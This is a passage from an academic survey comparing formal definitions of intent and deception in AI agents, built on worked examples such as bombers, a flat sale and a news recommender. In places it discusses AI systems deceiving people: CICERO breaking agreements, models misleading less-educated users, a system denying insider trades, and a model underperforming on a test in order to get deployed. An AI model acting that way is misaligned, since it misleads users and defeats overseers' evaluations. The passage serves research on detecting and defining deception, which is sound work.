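and no smaller part of $O$ would satisfy the same inequality. Here $O \leftarrow O_a$ means that the variables in $O$ keep the values they would have had under $a$. To intend a particular outcome, the agent must also consider it possible and prefer it to the other values those variables might take.

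The definition uses sets because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains 50 from each death. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so if each death were tested separately, he would count as intending neither. If both deaths were certain, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he counts as intending both when they are tested together.

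The rule that no smaller set will do excludes side effects. It also determines whether the tactical bomber intends the deaths if he is pleased about them. If they are worth 2 to him, he would fly even if the factory were already in ruins, so he intends them as well. If they are worth only 0.5, he wouldn't fly for them alone, so they count as a welcome side effect under the test.

### Choices that change the verdict

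The definition doesn't fix the reference set, which is the set of actions that the agent's choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run, so he chooses the first, which is worth 8. If he were guaranteed the five schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch. He would not switch if he were guaranteed the four clinics instead. So when the first programme is compared with the second, the definition implies that he intends the schools but not the clinics, which seems wrong. He intends both if we compare his choice only with doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think doing nothing is often the natural comparison, though they sometimes add the option that society considers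 morally right.

Whether someone intended a death can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, and the trolley stops because of the collision, then the person who diverted it intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model has a variable only for the death, that person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the second model if the person diverting the trolley can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

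The terror bomber's lawyer could likewise argue that the government surrendered because its people had been bombed, and that their deaths were a further effect that played no part in the plan. The equations can't show that this is a poor excuse, so somebody has to decide which variables the bomber may treat as separate.

### Intending an outcome only where it makes a difference

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea of fixing an outcome in advance but object to the rule that an intended outcome must be the best one available. Their example is a recommender that tries to maximise the time people spend watching videos. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, but sometimes a user does so with the app running, which serves its goal even better than ordinary watching. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends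 the user to fall asleep with the app running and doesn't intend ordinary watching, even though ordinary watching is the reason for its choice.

Ward and colleagues instead fix outcomes only in particular settings. A setting specifies everything the model leaves to chance, such as whether this user is about to fall asleep. They look for the smallest set of outcomes and settings for which this would remove the agent's reason to act. A sleeping user leaves the app running whatever the recommender shows her, so fixing her behaviour in advance removes none of the recommender's reasons. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

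The false headline about the bank illustrates the difference. Under both definitions, as under the adaptation test, the false belief is a means to clicks and the loss is a side effect. If the same people believed the story anyway, the accurate headline would get the same 37 clicks per hundred users. But 3 of the 30 believers are also curious people who would have clicked on anything. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender doesn't intend their false beliefs, because those beliefs gained it no clicks.

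The beliefs of a modern AI system are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intent. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed, again with the smallest possible set of outcomes and settings. They prove that this definition is equivalent to the one based on beliefs if the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility.

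One of their tests on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, shows how the behavioural version can go wrong. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that it had, but the mention made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. In both cases, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make C-4. Any test that intervenes by telling a language model something has this problem, since the model may react to other information in the same sentence.

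### Direct and oblique intent

The tactical bomber did not intend to kill anyone if intent covers only what he acted in order to achieve. Criminal law often treats people like him more harshly than that definition would suggest. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes two kinds of intent, mainly from English law. One, direct intent, covers what a person acts in order to bring about, including any necessary means. For example, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. The result doesn't have to be likely, because otherwise people could attempt crimes with impunity whenever success was unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intended to kill if he hits his target.

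Oblique intent also covers side effects that a person foresees as virtually certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb explodes.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, works through a version in which the bomber owns the plane. The insurance is worth 100 to him, and the alternative is a shopping trip worth 1. If the payout were certain, he would go shopping. If only the deaths were certain, he would still plant the bomb, so he didn't directly intend them. Ashton's formal version says that someone who directly intends one outcome also obliquely intends a separate side effect if

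$$P(\text{side effect} \mid a) > C \quad \text{or} \quad P(\text{side effect} \mid a,\ \text{intended outcome}) > C$$

for some threshold $C$ between 0 and 1. The second condition deals with unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably live, but they will certainly die if the owner gets what he wants. He therefore obliquely intends their deaths at any threshold.

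For the bank headline, the first probability is 0.30, because 30% of users lose money. Given a click, it rises to about 0.81, because 30 of every 37 people who click are believers. Neither is close to virtual certainty for a single user. But if the recommender shows the headline to a hundred people, somebody is practically certain to lose money. The verdict therefore depends on whether the side effect is defined as "this user loses money" or "some user loses money". Ashton makes the related point about recklessness that a tiny risk becomes large when an automated system repeats it often enough.

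The formal version is also too broad as written. Its first condition doesn't require the action to make any difference, so if the plane was certain to take off with or without the bomb, the owner counts as having obliquely intended the takeoff. English jury directions avoid this by requiring death to be a virtual certainty "as a result of the defendant's actions", and one could add a similar requirement to the formula.

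A harder case is a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will injure her badly but that the fire would kill her. Under the formula, the father obliquely intends the injury. The legal scholar J. C. Smith wanted an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the result, and Ashton notes that defences such as necessity can excuse intentional acts. People who want such an exception probably accept that the father knew she would be injured but object to blaming him for it.

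### Plans and commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory starts from intentions about the future and treats an intention as a commitment to a partly filled-in plan. Someone who intends to fly to Paris on Friday stops debating whether to go, looks for a ticket, and turns down invitations for Friday evening. If the townspeople leave before the raid, the terror bomber has to find another time or target, but the tactical bomber can keep to his plan.

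In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into a logic with operators for beliefs and goals. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough summary, an agent intends an outcome if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring the outcome about, and it did not intend the opposite before carrying out the plan. The definition must also ensure that the agent stays committed over time. The logic has no utilities or counterfactuals, so it can't express the comparison we used for the bombers.

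The planning view and the counterfactual test disagree about an agent who sticks to a plan for too long. Suppose the terror bomber decided last week to bomb the town. He has since learned that dropping leaflets would bring about the same surrender without any deaths, and would reduce his utility by 0.5 instead of 1, but he goes ahead without reconsidering. On the planning view, he plainly intended to kill people. Under both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and Ward and colleagues' belief-based definition, he intended nothing, provided that leaflets are in the reference set. Leaflets have a utility of 9.5 and bombing has a utility of 9, so leaflets are better even with no outcomes fixed in advance. The smallest set of outcomes we need to fix to remove his reason to bomb is therefore the empty set.

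Leaving leaflets out of the reference set restores the right answer, but only by pretending he didn't have that option. The problem arises because, under these definitions, we infer an agent's reasons by assuming it chose well. Ashton also considers this a strong assumption, since real agents have limited rationality and we may not know what they value.

### The state an agent plans towards

Some older AI programs kept a list of their intentions, so an investigator could read them in the code. Learned policies usually have no such list, so Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence of intent in the policy itself. They use "intention" to mean only the state of the world that an agent plans towards. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states,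 a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculate the probability that the car's policy leads to a collision from a given state, $P_\pi$, along with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would produce. The intention quotient is

$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

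The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the car could have influenced the outcome. If reasonable policies could have made the probability of the collision as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1, and the car's policy made it 0.8, the quotient is about 0.88 and the scope is 0.8. Both are averaged over the states leading up to the collision, and the average for the quotient gives more weight to states where the car had more influence.

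High values of both the quotient and the scope count as evidence of intent. A low quotient with a large scope is evidence against intent, and a small scope is inconclusive. The user chooses the thresholds and decides which policies are reasonable, for example by excluding policies that stop the car when nobody is near. If the evidence is inconclusive, the method examines similar scenarios, such as one where the pedestrian was visible earlier. In a case study with several driving agents, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used the method to distinguish "intentional" from "accidental" collisions.

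The quotient doesn't distinguish the two bombers. If the only options are to bomb or stay at home, both men choose the one that makes the deaths most likely, so the quotient and the scope are both 1. Moving the factory to an empty valley and letting each man choose a target would distinguish them, because the tactical bomber would still bomb the factory and his quotient for deaths would drop to 0. But the method examines other scenarios only when the first is inconclusive, and here the first is conclusive. Always checking a few variations would help.

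### A policy with no model of the world

A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward in which situations, without learning to predict what those actions will do. After training, it just looks up an action for each situation. It is not obvious that such an agent can act "in order to" bring anything about.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free reinforcement learning agents can act with intent. They compare the agents' behavior to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, intuitive human thinking. People often act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating first, so intent doesn't seem to require explicit planning each time. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment.

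Ashton and Franklin apply a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The agent's reward function stands in for the desire. During training, actions that led to X became more likely, so one might say that the policy contains the belief and acts on it. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

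Duff also offers a test of failure, under which an agent intends an effect if its action would be a failure, by the agent's own standards, without that effect. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation, and Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for outcomes that would bring less reward than expected. This seems to work better for ends than for means. If a user clicks on a headline without believing it, the recommender still gets the reward it expected for the click, so her disbelief doesn't count as a failure. Ashton and Franklin hold that anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means to it, but they acknowledge that someone outside the agent would have to work out what those means are.

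They conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only if we consider it together with its training environment. This leaves open whether the reason for an action belongs to the finished policy or to the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar verdict about a thermostat, which they count as an agent only together with its designers.

Ward and colleagues can apply their behavioural definition without finding a model inside the agent. They used it on agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running there when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end, so it had intended to get the coin. But Ward and colleagues cite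 a result of Richens and Everitt that an agent which adapts almost optimally to a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. So an agent that passed the test under all those changes would have a model of the world, even if nobody designed it to have one.

### The same cases under each approach

A dagger marks a verdict that follows from a definition, or from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's summary of Cohen and Levesque, but does not appear in any of the papers.

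| Case | Counterfactual test | Direct and oblique intent | Planning view | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreseen but unwanted side effect | Not intended | Obliquely intended, if virtually certain | Not intended, since the agent wouldn't look for another way to cause it† | Evidence of intent, if the agent's action made it as likely as possible† |
| An unlikely outcome that the agent hopes for | Intended | Directly intended | Not intended, if the agent must believe the plan will work† | Not enough evidence, because the scope is small† |
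| A failed attempt | Intended | Directly intended, and often punishable as an attempt | Intended, if the agent expected to succeed† | Evidence of intent, if success had been likely† |
| A trained policy with no model of the world | Intended, if the policy changes when the outcome is guaranteed | Disputed; Ashton and Franklin say it can intend | No plan, so no intention† | Applies as usual, since it needs only the policy† |

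The second row depends partly on how people use words. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, though they admit that we would normally say she hopes to win it. Courts can't use this distinction between hoping and intending to acquit the distant assassin.

Ward and colleagues' definition is less clear about failed attempts than the table suggests. Their formula determines which outcomes an agent intentionally causes in a given setting, and when the assassin misses, he causes no death. They still say the definition handles failure, because it depends on the agent's own model. In the assassin's model, the bullet hits in some settings, and in those settings he intentionally causes the death.

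### One concept or several

The approaches seem to serve different purposes. The counterfactual test is used to explain why an agent acted, and oblique intent to decide what we may blame it for. The planning view is most useful for predicting what the agent will do next, for example whether it will look for another way to kill people after a raid fails. The intention quotient is used after a harmful event to find evidence about responsibility, and Cano Córdoba (2025) describes it in *Towards Responsible AI* as a retrospective analysis.

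Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate the first two questions. They define an agent's blameworthiness for an outcome by how much more likely its action made the outcome than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative required a sacrifice. By this measure, the two bombers are equally blameworthy for the deaths, although only one intended them. An agent can also intend an outcome without being blameworthy for it. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but somebody else was waiting to make Jones shoot Smith if he hadn't. Jones intended the death, but if the backup plan was certain to work, his blameworthiness is zero. We should expect such differences because intent and blameworthiness are separate concepts.

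Someone who thinks intent is one concept could reply that direct intent comes first and explains the rest. Ashton's formula applies only to an agent that already directly intends something, and adds a rule about what it foresaw. An agent's reasons also let us predict what it will do, because an agent that acts to bring about the deaths will stop once they are guaranteed and try again if they don't happen. Ward and colleagues' equivalence theorem supports this part of the reply. They also say their definition meets six of Ashton's seven requirements for intent in algorithms, all except oblique intent. Those six include commitment, which they represent by having the agent choose a policy that covers all its future decisions.

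This works for side effects. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, has separate words for the two kinds of intent. A person acts "purposely" if the result was his aim and "knowingly" if he was practically certain of it. An American prosecutor could fully describe what both bombers did without using the word "intent", and the only remaining dispute would be how severely to punish each of them. Surveys suggest that ordinary usage is less consistent, because people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful.

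The reply is weaker for commitment. A policy can cover all of an agent's future decisions without committing the agent to anything in Bratman's sense, for example if the agent reconsiders everything each morning. The equivalence theorem also assumes that the agent always responds optimally, whereas people make plans partly because they can't work out the best response every time.

The case of the bomber who ignores the leaflets, however, doesn't require a second concept of intent. Almost anyone would say he intended the deaths, even someone who only wanted to know why he dropped the bombs. The counterfactual definitions get this case wrong by their own standard. Fixing them would mean counting reasons that moved the agent even though they weren't good enough by his own preferences.

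## Test cases for deception

Definitions of deception depend on the other three concepts. Some are based on the sender's intent, one on whether the message left the listener worse off, and others on the goal the message served. People who disagree about intent, harm or goals will therefore often disagree about deception too. Many researchers don't formally define deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* reports a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition.

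We can compare four existing definitions using one imaginary sale. A seller offers a flat for 60. It is worth 100 to the buyer if it is dry and 0 if it is damp. She thinks the two are equally likely, so on average it is worth 50 to her and she wouldn't buy it. The seller knows the flat is damp. He tells her, truthfully, that he has just painted it. She thinks fresh paint is four times as likely in a dry flat as in a damp one, so her probability that the flat is dry rises to 0.8. The flat now seems worth 80 to her, so she buys it and loses 60.

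### Four definitions

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, formalise an idea of the philosopher Thomas Carson, for whom deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. In their definition, a sender deceives a target about a proposition $\phi$ if:

- the sender intends to bring about the target's decision;
- the target believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
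- the sender does not believe $\phi$.

They define belief by behaviour. Someone believes $\phi$ if she acts as though she knew it was true and would have acted differently had she known it was false. They adapt their definition of intent from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, which fixes the outcome in advance.

Their main example is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend or retreat. Its enemy attacks only if the army retreats. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak army therefore gets 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so the army defends whether it is strong or weak, and the enemy never attacks. When the army is weak, the enemy still acts as though it were strong, and the army has deceived it.

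All three clauses also hold for the flat if $\phi$ is "the flat is dry". The seller mentioned the paint to get a sale, and would have had no reason to mention it if the sale had been certain. The buyer acts as she would if she knew the flat was dry, and she wouldn't have bought it if she had known it was damp. The seller doesn't believe it is dry, though this would be harder to establish if he were a machine.

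A definition of belief based on behaviour makes the verdict depend on the flat's price. If the flat had cost 85, the buyer would have declined to buy it with the same probability of 0.8 in mind, and so would have counted as believing that it was damp. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one.

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by what it costs the listener. They compare the reward she would have received by acting on her prior beliefs with the reward she gets after hearing the speaker:

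$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a_L^t\sim\pi_L(b_L^0)}\left[r_L(s,a_L^t)\right]-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a_S^t\sim\pi_S,\;a_L^t\sim\pi_L(b_L^t)}\left[r_L(s,a_L^t)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, $r_L$ is the listener's reward, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ are the two policies. The listener's belief is $b_L^0$ before the conversation and $b_L^t$ at step $t$. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, neutral if it is zero, and altruistic if it is negative. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the text is clear that a loss to the listener means positive regret.)

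If the buyer had acted on her prior beliefs, she wouldn't have bought the flat and would have got 0. She got −60, so her regret is 60. The reward can also be the accuracy of her beliefs. The true probability that the flat is dry is 0, and her estimate rose from 0.5 to 0.8, so by that measure her regret is 0.3.

The other two definitions come from surveys both titled *AI Deception*. In the 2023 survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The system needn't have beliefs or goals in any strict sense, or be trying to produce false beliefs. A single sale can't be systematic, but the seller would meet the definition if he painted all his damp flats and told every buyer about the paint.

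In the 2025 survey, Chen, Fang and colleagues call a signal deceptive if:

- the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
- that action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
- the receiver's belief is misaligned with the sender's.

The last clause is odd because the survey's abstract refers to false beliefs, while the clause compares the receiver's belief with the sender's and allows the receiver's belief to be true. The flat sale still meets all three conditions. The seller gets 60 for something worthless, buying is sensible for someone who is 80% sure that the flat is dry, and the seller thinks it is damp.

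The sale is deception under all four definitions even though the seller said nothing false, so a test for false statements alone would not have detected it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The definitions lead to different verdicts when we change the story. None of the papers discusses this sale, so I reached each verdict below by applying the definitions myself. To apply Park and colleagues' definition, I assume that the seller treats all his buyers the same way.

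| Case | Ward and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues (lost reward) | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He mentions the paint | Deception | Deception, 60 | Deception | Deception |
| He honestly but wrongly says the flat is dry | No | Deception, 60 | Only if such mistakes form a pattern that serves another aim | No |
| He lies that it is dry, and she ignores him | No | No, 0 | No | No |
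| He says nothing, and she doesn't buy | No | No, 0 | No | No |
| He says nothing, the price is 40, and she buys | Deception | No, 0 | Unclear, since he didn't change her belief | Deception, if silence is a signal |
| The flat is dry, and he invents an inspection to sell it | Deception about the inspection | No, −40 | Deception | Deception |
| He calls every flat dry without checking, and this one is damp | Deception | Deception, 60 | Deception | Only if he keeps doing it because it sells flats |
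| He wrongly thinks the flat is damp and mentions the paint | No | No, −40 | No | Deception |

In the last case, the seller tries to trick the buyer but accidentally leads her to the truth. The flat is dry, she believes it is dry, and she gains 40. Only Chen and colleagues' definition counts this as deception, because her belief differs from his. Most people would probably say he tried to deceive her and failed. The definition would avoid this result if it also compared her belief with the facts.

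#### Honest mistakes

Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time. If the umpire sincerely calls a ball in when it was out, the player forms a false belief, but the umpire hasn't deceived anyone. The regret measure can't distinguish this mistake from deception because it doesn't depend on the sender's beliefs. For example, the buyer loses 60 whether the seller is deceiving them or has never looked behind the wardrobe.

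Park and colleagues say that what matters for reducing risk is whether an AI system shows patterns of behaviour that we would call deceptive in a human. But they also count it as deception when language models repeat common misconceptions from their training data, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. We wouldn't call a person deceptive for reading this somewhere and passing it on. They have a better case when they cite evidence that models give more of these wrong answers to users who seem less educated, since that looks less like an innocent error.

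#### Silence

If the seller says nothing, the buyer's belief that the flat is dry stays at 0.5, so she doesn't buy at a price of 60, but at 40 she buys and loses 40. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the seller deceived her in the second case if he kept quiet to get the sale, because she acts as though the flat were dry and he knows it isn't. But her regret is zero, because she did what she would have done without him.

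This result depends on the baseline. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) also measures deception by regret, but compares the victim's decision with that of someone who reasons more deeply than the deceiver and can work out what he is doing. Such a buyer might realise that the owner of a dry flat would have said it was dry, and so refuse to buy, which would make the real buyer's regret 40. In the original sale, both baselines give a regret of 60.

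Philosophers also disagree about when silence is deceptive. One question listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can also mean keeping someone from learning the truth.

#### A falsehood that helps

Suppose the flat is dry and the seller knows it, but he can't persuade the buyer. He falsely tells her that an inspector checked it last week. Her probability that it is dry rises to 0.8, and she buys it and gains 40.

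The seller was altruistic by the lost-reward measure. If we instead measure the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs, the result depends on which beliefs we count. Her belief about damp improved, since her error fell from 0.5 to 0.2. But suppose that her probability that an inspector had visited rose from 0.1 to 0.9, when none had. Her total error across both beliefs then rose from 0.6 to 1.1, so the seller was deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues ask what to say when someone's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter to their reward, and they leave the question for future research.

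In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use "deceptive regret" for a different measure than in their earlier work. Here it means the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in either direction. Under this definition, mentioning the paint scores 0.3. A seller who honestly says that the flat is damp, and so lowers the buyer's probability that it is dry from 0.5 to 0.1, scores 0.4 and therefore counts as more deceptive. They recognise this problem and propose another measure, belief misalignment, which subtracts the listener's error before the conversation from her error afterwards. It gives the seller who mentions the paint 0.3 and the honest seller −0.4.

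#### A seller who doesn't care

A seller who says every flat is dry without checking isn't lying in the usual sense, because he has no idea whether that's true. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception still covers him, since it requires only that he not believe what he leads the buyer to believe. Some philosophers wouldn't say he deceives the buyer, because they require a deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false.

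Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from indifference to the truth by asking whether the behaviour is more common when it benefits the sender, whether it persists across similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. A seller is deceptive if he picked up this way of talking because it sells flats, but indifferent to the truth if he would talk this way even when he gained nothing, since any profit is then a coincidence.

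Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to report having done so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the system didn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of false report: denying a real trade, which protects the profits, and confessing to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If a system tends to make only the first kind, that is some evidence that it does so partly because the denial misleads people.

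A seller who flipped a coin to decide between "dry" and "damp" would pass this test, because he would mislabel dry flats as often as damp ones. If buyers believed him, he would still cause an average regret of 30 per damp flat. The seller who always says "dry" would fail, because his only errors are the ones that make money. But he would make the same errors if he had picked up the word from other people's advertisements, so the test can't show why he says it.

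### What deception inherits from intent

Ward and colleagues' first clause is about the target's decision, while Carson's idea was about the false belief. The difference matters in another of their examples, in which a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to a second submarine, but noise corrupts the message. They say this isn't deception because the sender didn't intend the false belief. But their clause doesn't mention the false belief, and the sender did intend to influence the second submarine's decision. The clause excludes this case only if it refers to the decision the target actually made, since the sender wanted the second submarine to avoid the mines and it sailed into them.

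This reading causes a problem when combined with the rule, taken from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that an intended outcome must be the best one available. Suppose that one buyer in a hundred likes fresh paint so much that she offers 70. The seller then intends to get an offer of 70. When an ordinary buyer pays the asking price of 60, he didn't intend that decision, so he didn't deceive her. If we keep the same definition of deception but use Ward, MacDermott and colleagues' revised definition of intent, the seller intends an offer of 70 from the enthusiast and a sale at 60 to everyone else, so he deceived them all.

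If we also accept oblique intent, the clause covers decisions the sender foresees as virtually certain. The verdicts in the table above stay the same, because in every case where the seller didn't deceive the buyer, he fails one of the other two clauses. Accepting oblique intent makes a difference when the buyer's decision is a side effect.

Suppose the law makes sellers fill in a form that asks about recent building work but not about damp. The seller lists the paint because the form asks for it, and he would have done so even if the buyer had already signed. He knows that once she reads the form, she is virtually certain to buy. She ends up with the same belief and the same loss of 60 as in the original sale. The seller deceived her if deception can involve oblique intent, but not if it requires direct intent.

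| Case | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test | Ward, MacDermott and colleagues' revision | Oblique intent also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| He mentions the paint to get a sale | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| He hopes for 70, and she pays 60 | No | Deception | Deception |
| He fills in the compulsory form | No | No | Deception |
| Noise almost always corrupts an honest warning about mines | No | No | Deception |
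| He mentions the damp, but she doesn't hear him | Deception | Deception | Deception |

Oblique intent handles the submarine case in the fourth row badly. It counts the sender as a deceiver even though the sender knows, when trying to send the message, that it probably won't get through. Requiring that the action made the outcome more likely, which Ashton's formula doesn't do, should help.

Changing the kind of intent won't fix the last row. The seller tells the buyer on the phone that the flat is near the station and that it is damp. The line is bad, she hears only about the station, and she buys. He mentioned the station in order to sell the flat, she acts as though it were dry, and he knows it isn't. All three clauses hold, even though he tried to tell her the truth. The obvious fix is to require that he intended the false belief, as Carson's definition does. The seller on the phone would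 then not count as deceiving the buyer, but the seller who mentioned the paint still would, because that seller needed the buyer to think the flat was dry.

Whether the recommender from the bank story deceived anyone depends on which decision we pick. If the decision is to click, then under the revised definition of intent it deceived the 27 in every hundred users who believed the story and wouldn't otherwise have clicked. If the decision is to withdraw savings, it deceived nobody, because the withdrawals were only a side effect. If we count oblique intent, we would have to say that it deceived somebody but nobody in particular, since among many users it is virtually certain that someone will withdraw savings, but not that any given user will.

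Whether a system deceives can also depend on whose intent counts. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* assesses intent by looking at the design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm is built the way it is. But the paper also warns that language models have learned to mislead people even though no researcher gave them that objective. On a strict reading of the definition, that behavior would not count as intentional, because the designers did not build the models to produce it.

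The definitions that avoid intent still depend on other disputed concepts. Regret is a form of counterfactual harm, so it needs a default. Suppose a second agent was about to tell the buyer the same thing about the paint. Abdulhai and colleagues' formula compares the buyer with someone who acts on her prior beliefs, and it still gives 60. But they also say that someone is deceived when she would have been better off never dealing with the speaker, and without this seller the buyer would have lost the 60 anyway. The same problem arises with the theft that Eve would have committed if Alice hadn't. Chen and colleagues' definition requires deciding what counts as a gain for the system, and therefore what its goal is.

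### Four disputes

The definitions give different answers to several questions. Some of these differences only reflect what people want a definition for.

#### Must it succeed?

All four definitions require deception to succeed, because a lie that nobody believes creates no false belief and causes no loss. That works for measuring damage, but it is less useful to an engineer testing a chatbot before release. If she already knows the answers to her questions, the chatbot can lie to her repeatedly without deceiving her. She therefore needs to measure attempts, but she can measure successes too, so I think the dispute over whether deception must succeed is only about words.

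#### Must it hurt?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates the question of what deceiving is from whether it is always wrong. The lost-reward measure partly conflates the two, since it classifies the seller who invented the inspector as altruistic. The buyer might well be glad to have the flat and still feel deceived by him.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that equating deception with a loss of reward may seem strange, but reply that the measure can handle white lies if one chooses the reward carefully, for example by rewarding accurate beliefs. That is a good answer for someone who wants a penalty to use in training, which is partly what they designed the measure for. But it means that what counts as deception depends mostly on the choice of reward.

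#### Must the sender know better?

How much it matters whether the seller lied depends on why we are asking. The buyer may want her money back whether the seller lied or made a mistake. Someone trying to prevent the next bad sale needs to know which it was, because a damp meter would help an honest seller avoid the mistake but wouldn't stop a dishonest one from lying. Chen and colleagues make the same argument about AI. They recommend better data and training for systems that make things up by accident, and adversarial tests and outside oversight for systems that deceive.

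Park and colleagues' examples from CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, show why the timing of the sender's belief matters too. In one game, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England. In another case, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues treat both as failures of honesty. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, only the first is clearly deception, because CICERO may have been planning to keep the second agreement when it made it. The word "betrayal" already covers an honest promise that someone later breaks, so this case doesn't seem to need a new theory of deception.

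The careless seller is a harder case. Some philosophers require a deceiver to believe that his claim is false, while others require only that he not believe it is true. Both groups are trying to describe ordinary deception, and they can't both be right about the seller.

#### Must it be intended?

Researchers often choose a definition of deception to suit their work. Park and colleagues want to reduce risk, so their definition includes behaviour that nobody intended. Shkolnikov says that this definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse for finding out why a model did something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale from research on animals, which runs from passive deception, such as camouflage, through conditioned deception to the complex social deception of some primates and crows. The paper covers only the detection of the complex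 kind, which includes an AI system deliberately doing badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed. These definitions don't conflict as long as nobody uses a detector built for one kind of deception to declare a system free of the others.

But the disagreement remains even when we consider only humans. On the traditional view, misleading someone by accident isn't deceiving them. *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* argues that people can deceive without intending to mislead, and sometimes even while intending not to. Both views are meant to define deception, and both are about humans, so they are rival answers to the same question.

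The seller with the compulsory form is a good test of whether the two sides disagree only about the word "deception". They can agree about why he filled in the form, what he knew the buyer would think, and how much she lost. If they also agree about what he owes her, it doesn't matter whether they call it deception. I suspect many of them wouldn't agree, because people who say he deceived her usually mean that he should give the money back.

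## How verdicts of deception depend on what a machine believes

Under Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's definition, the seller who wrongly says that his flat is dry isn't a deceiver, because he believes it. We usually know how to find out what a human seller believed, but researchers disagree about what would count as finding out what a language model believes.

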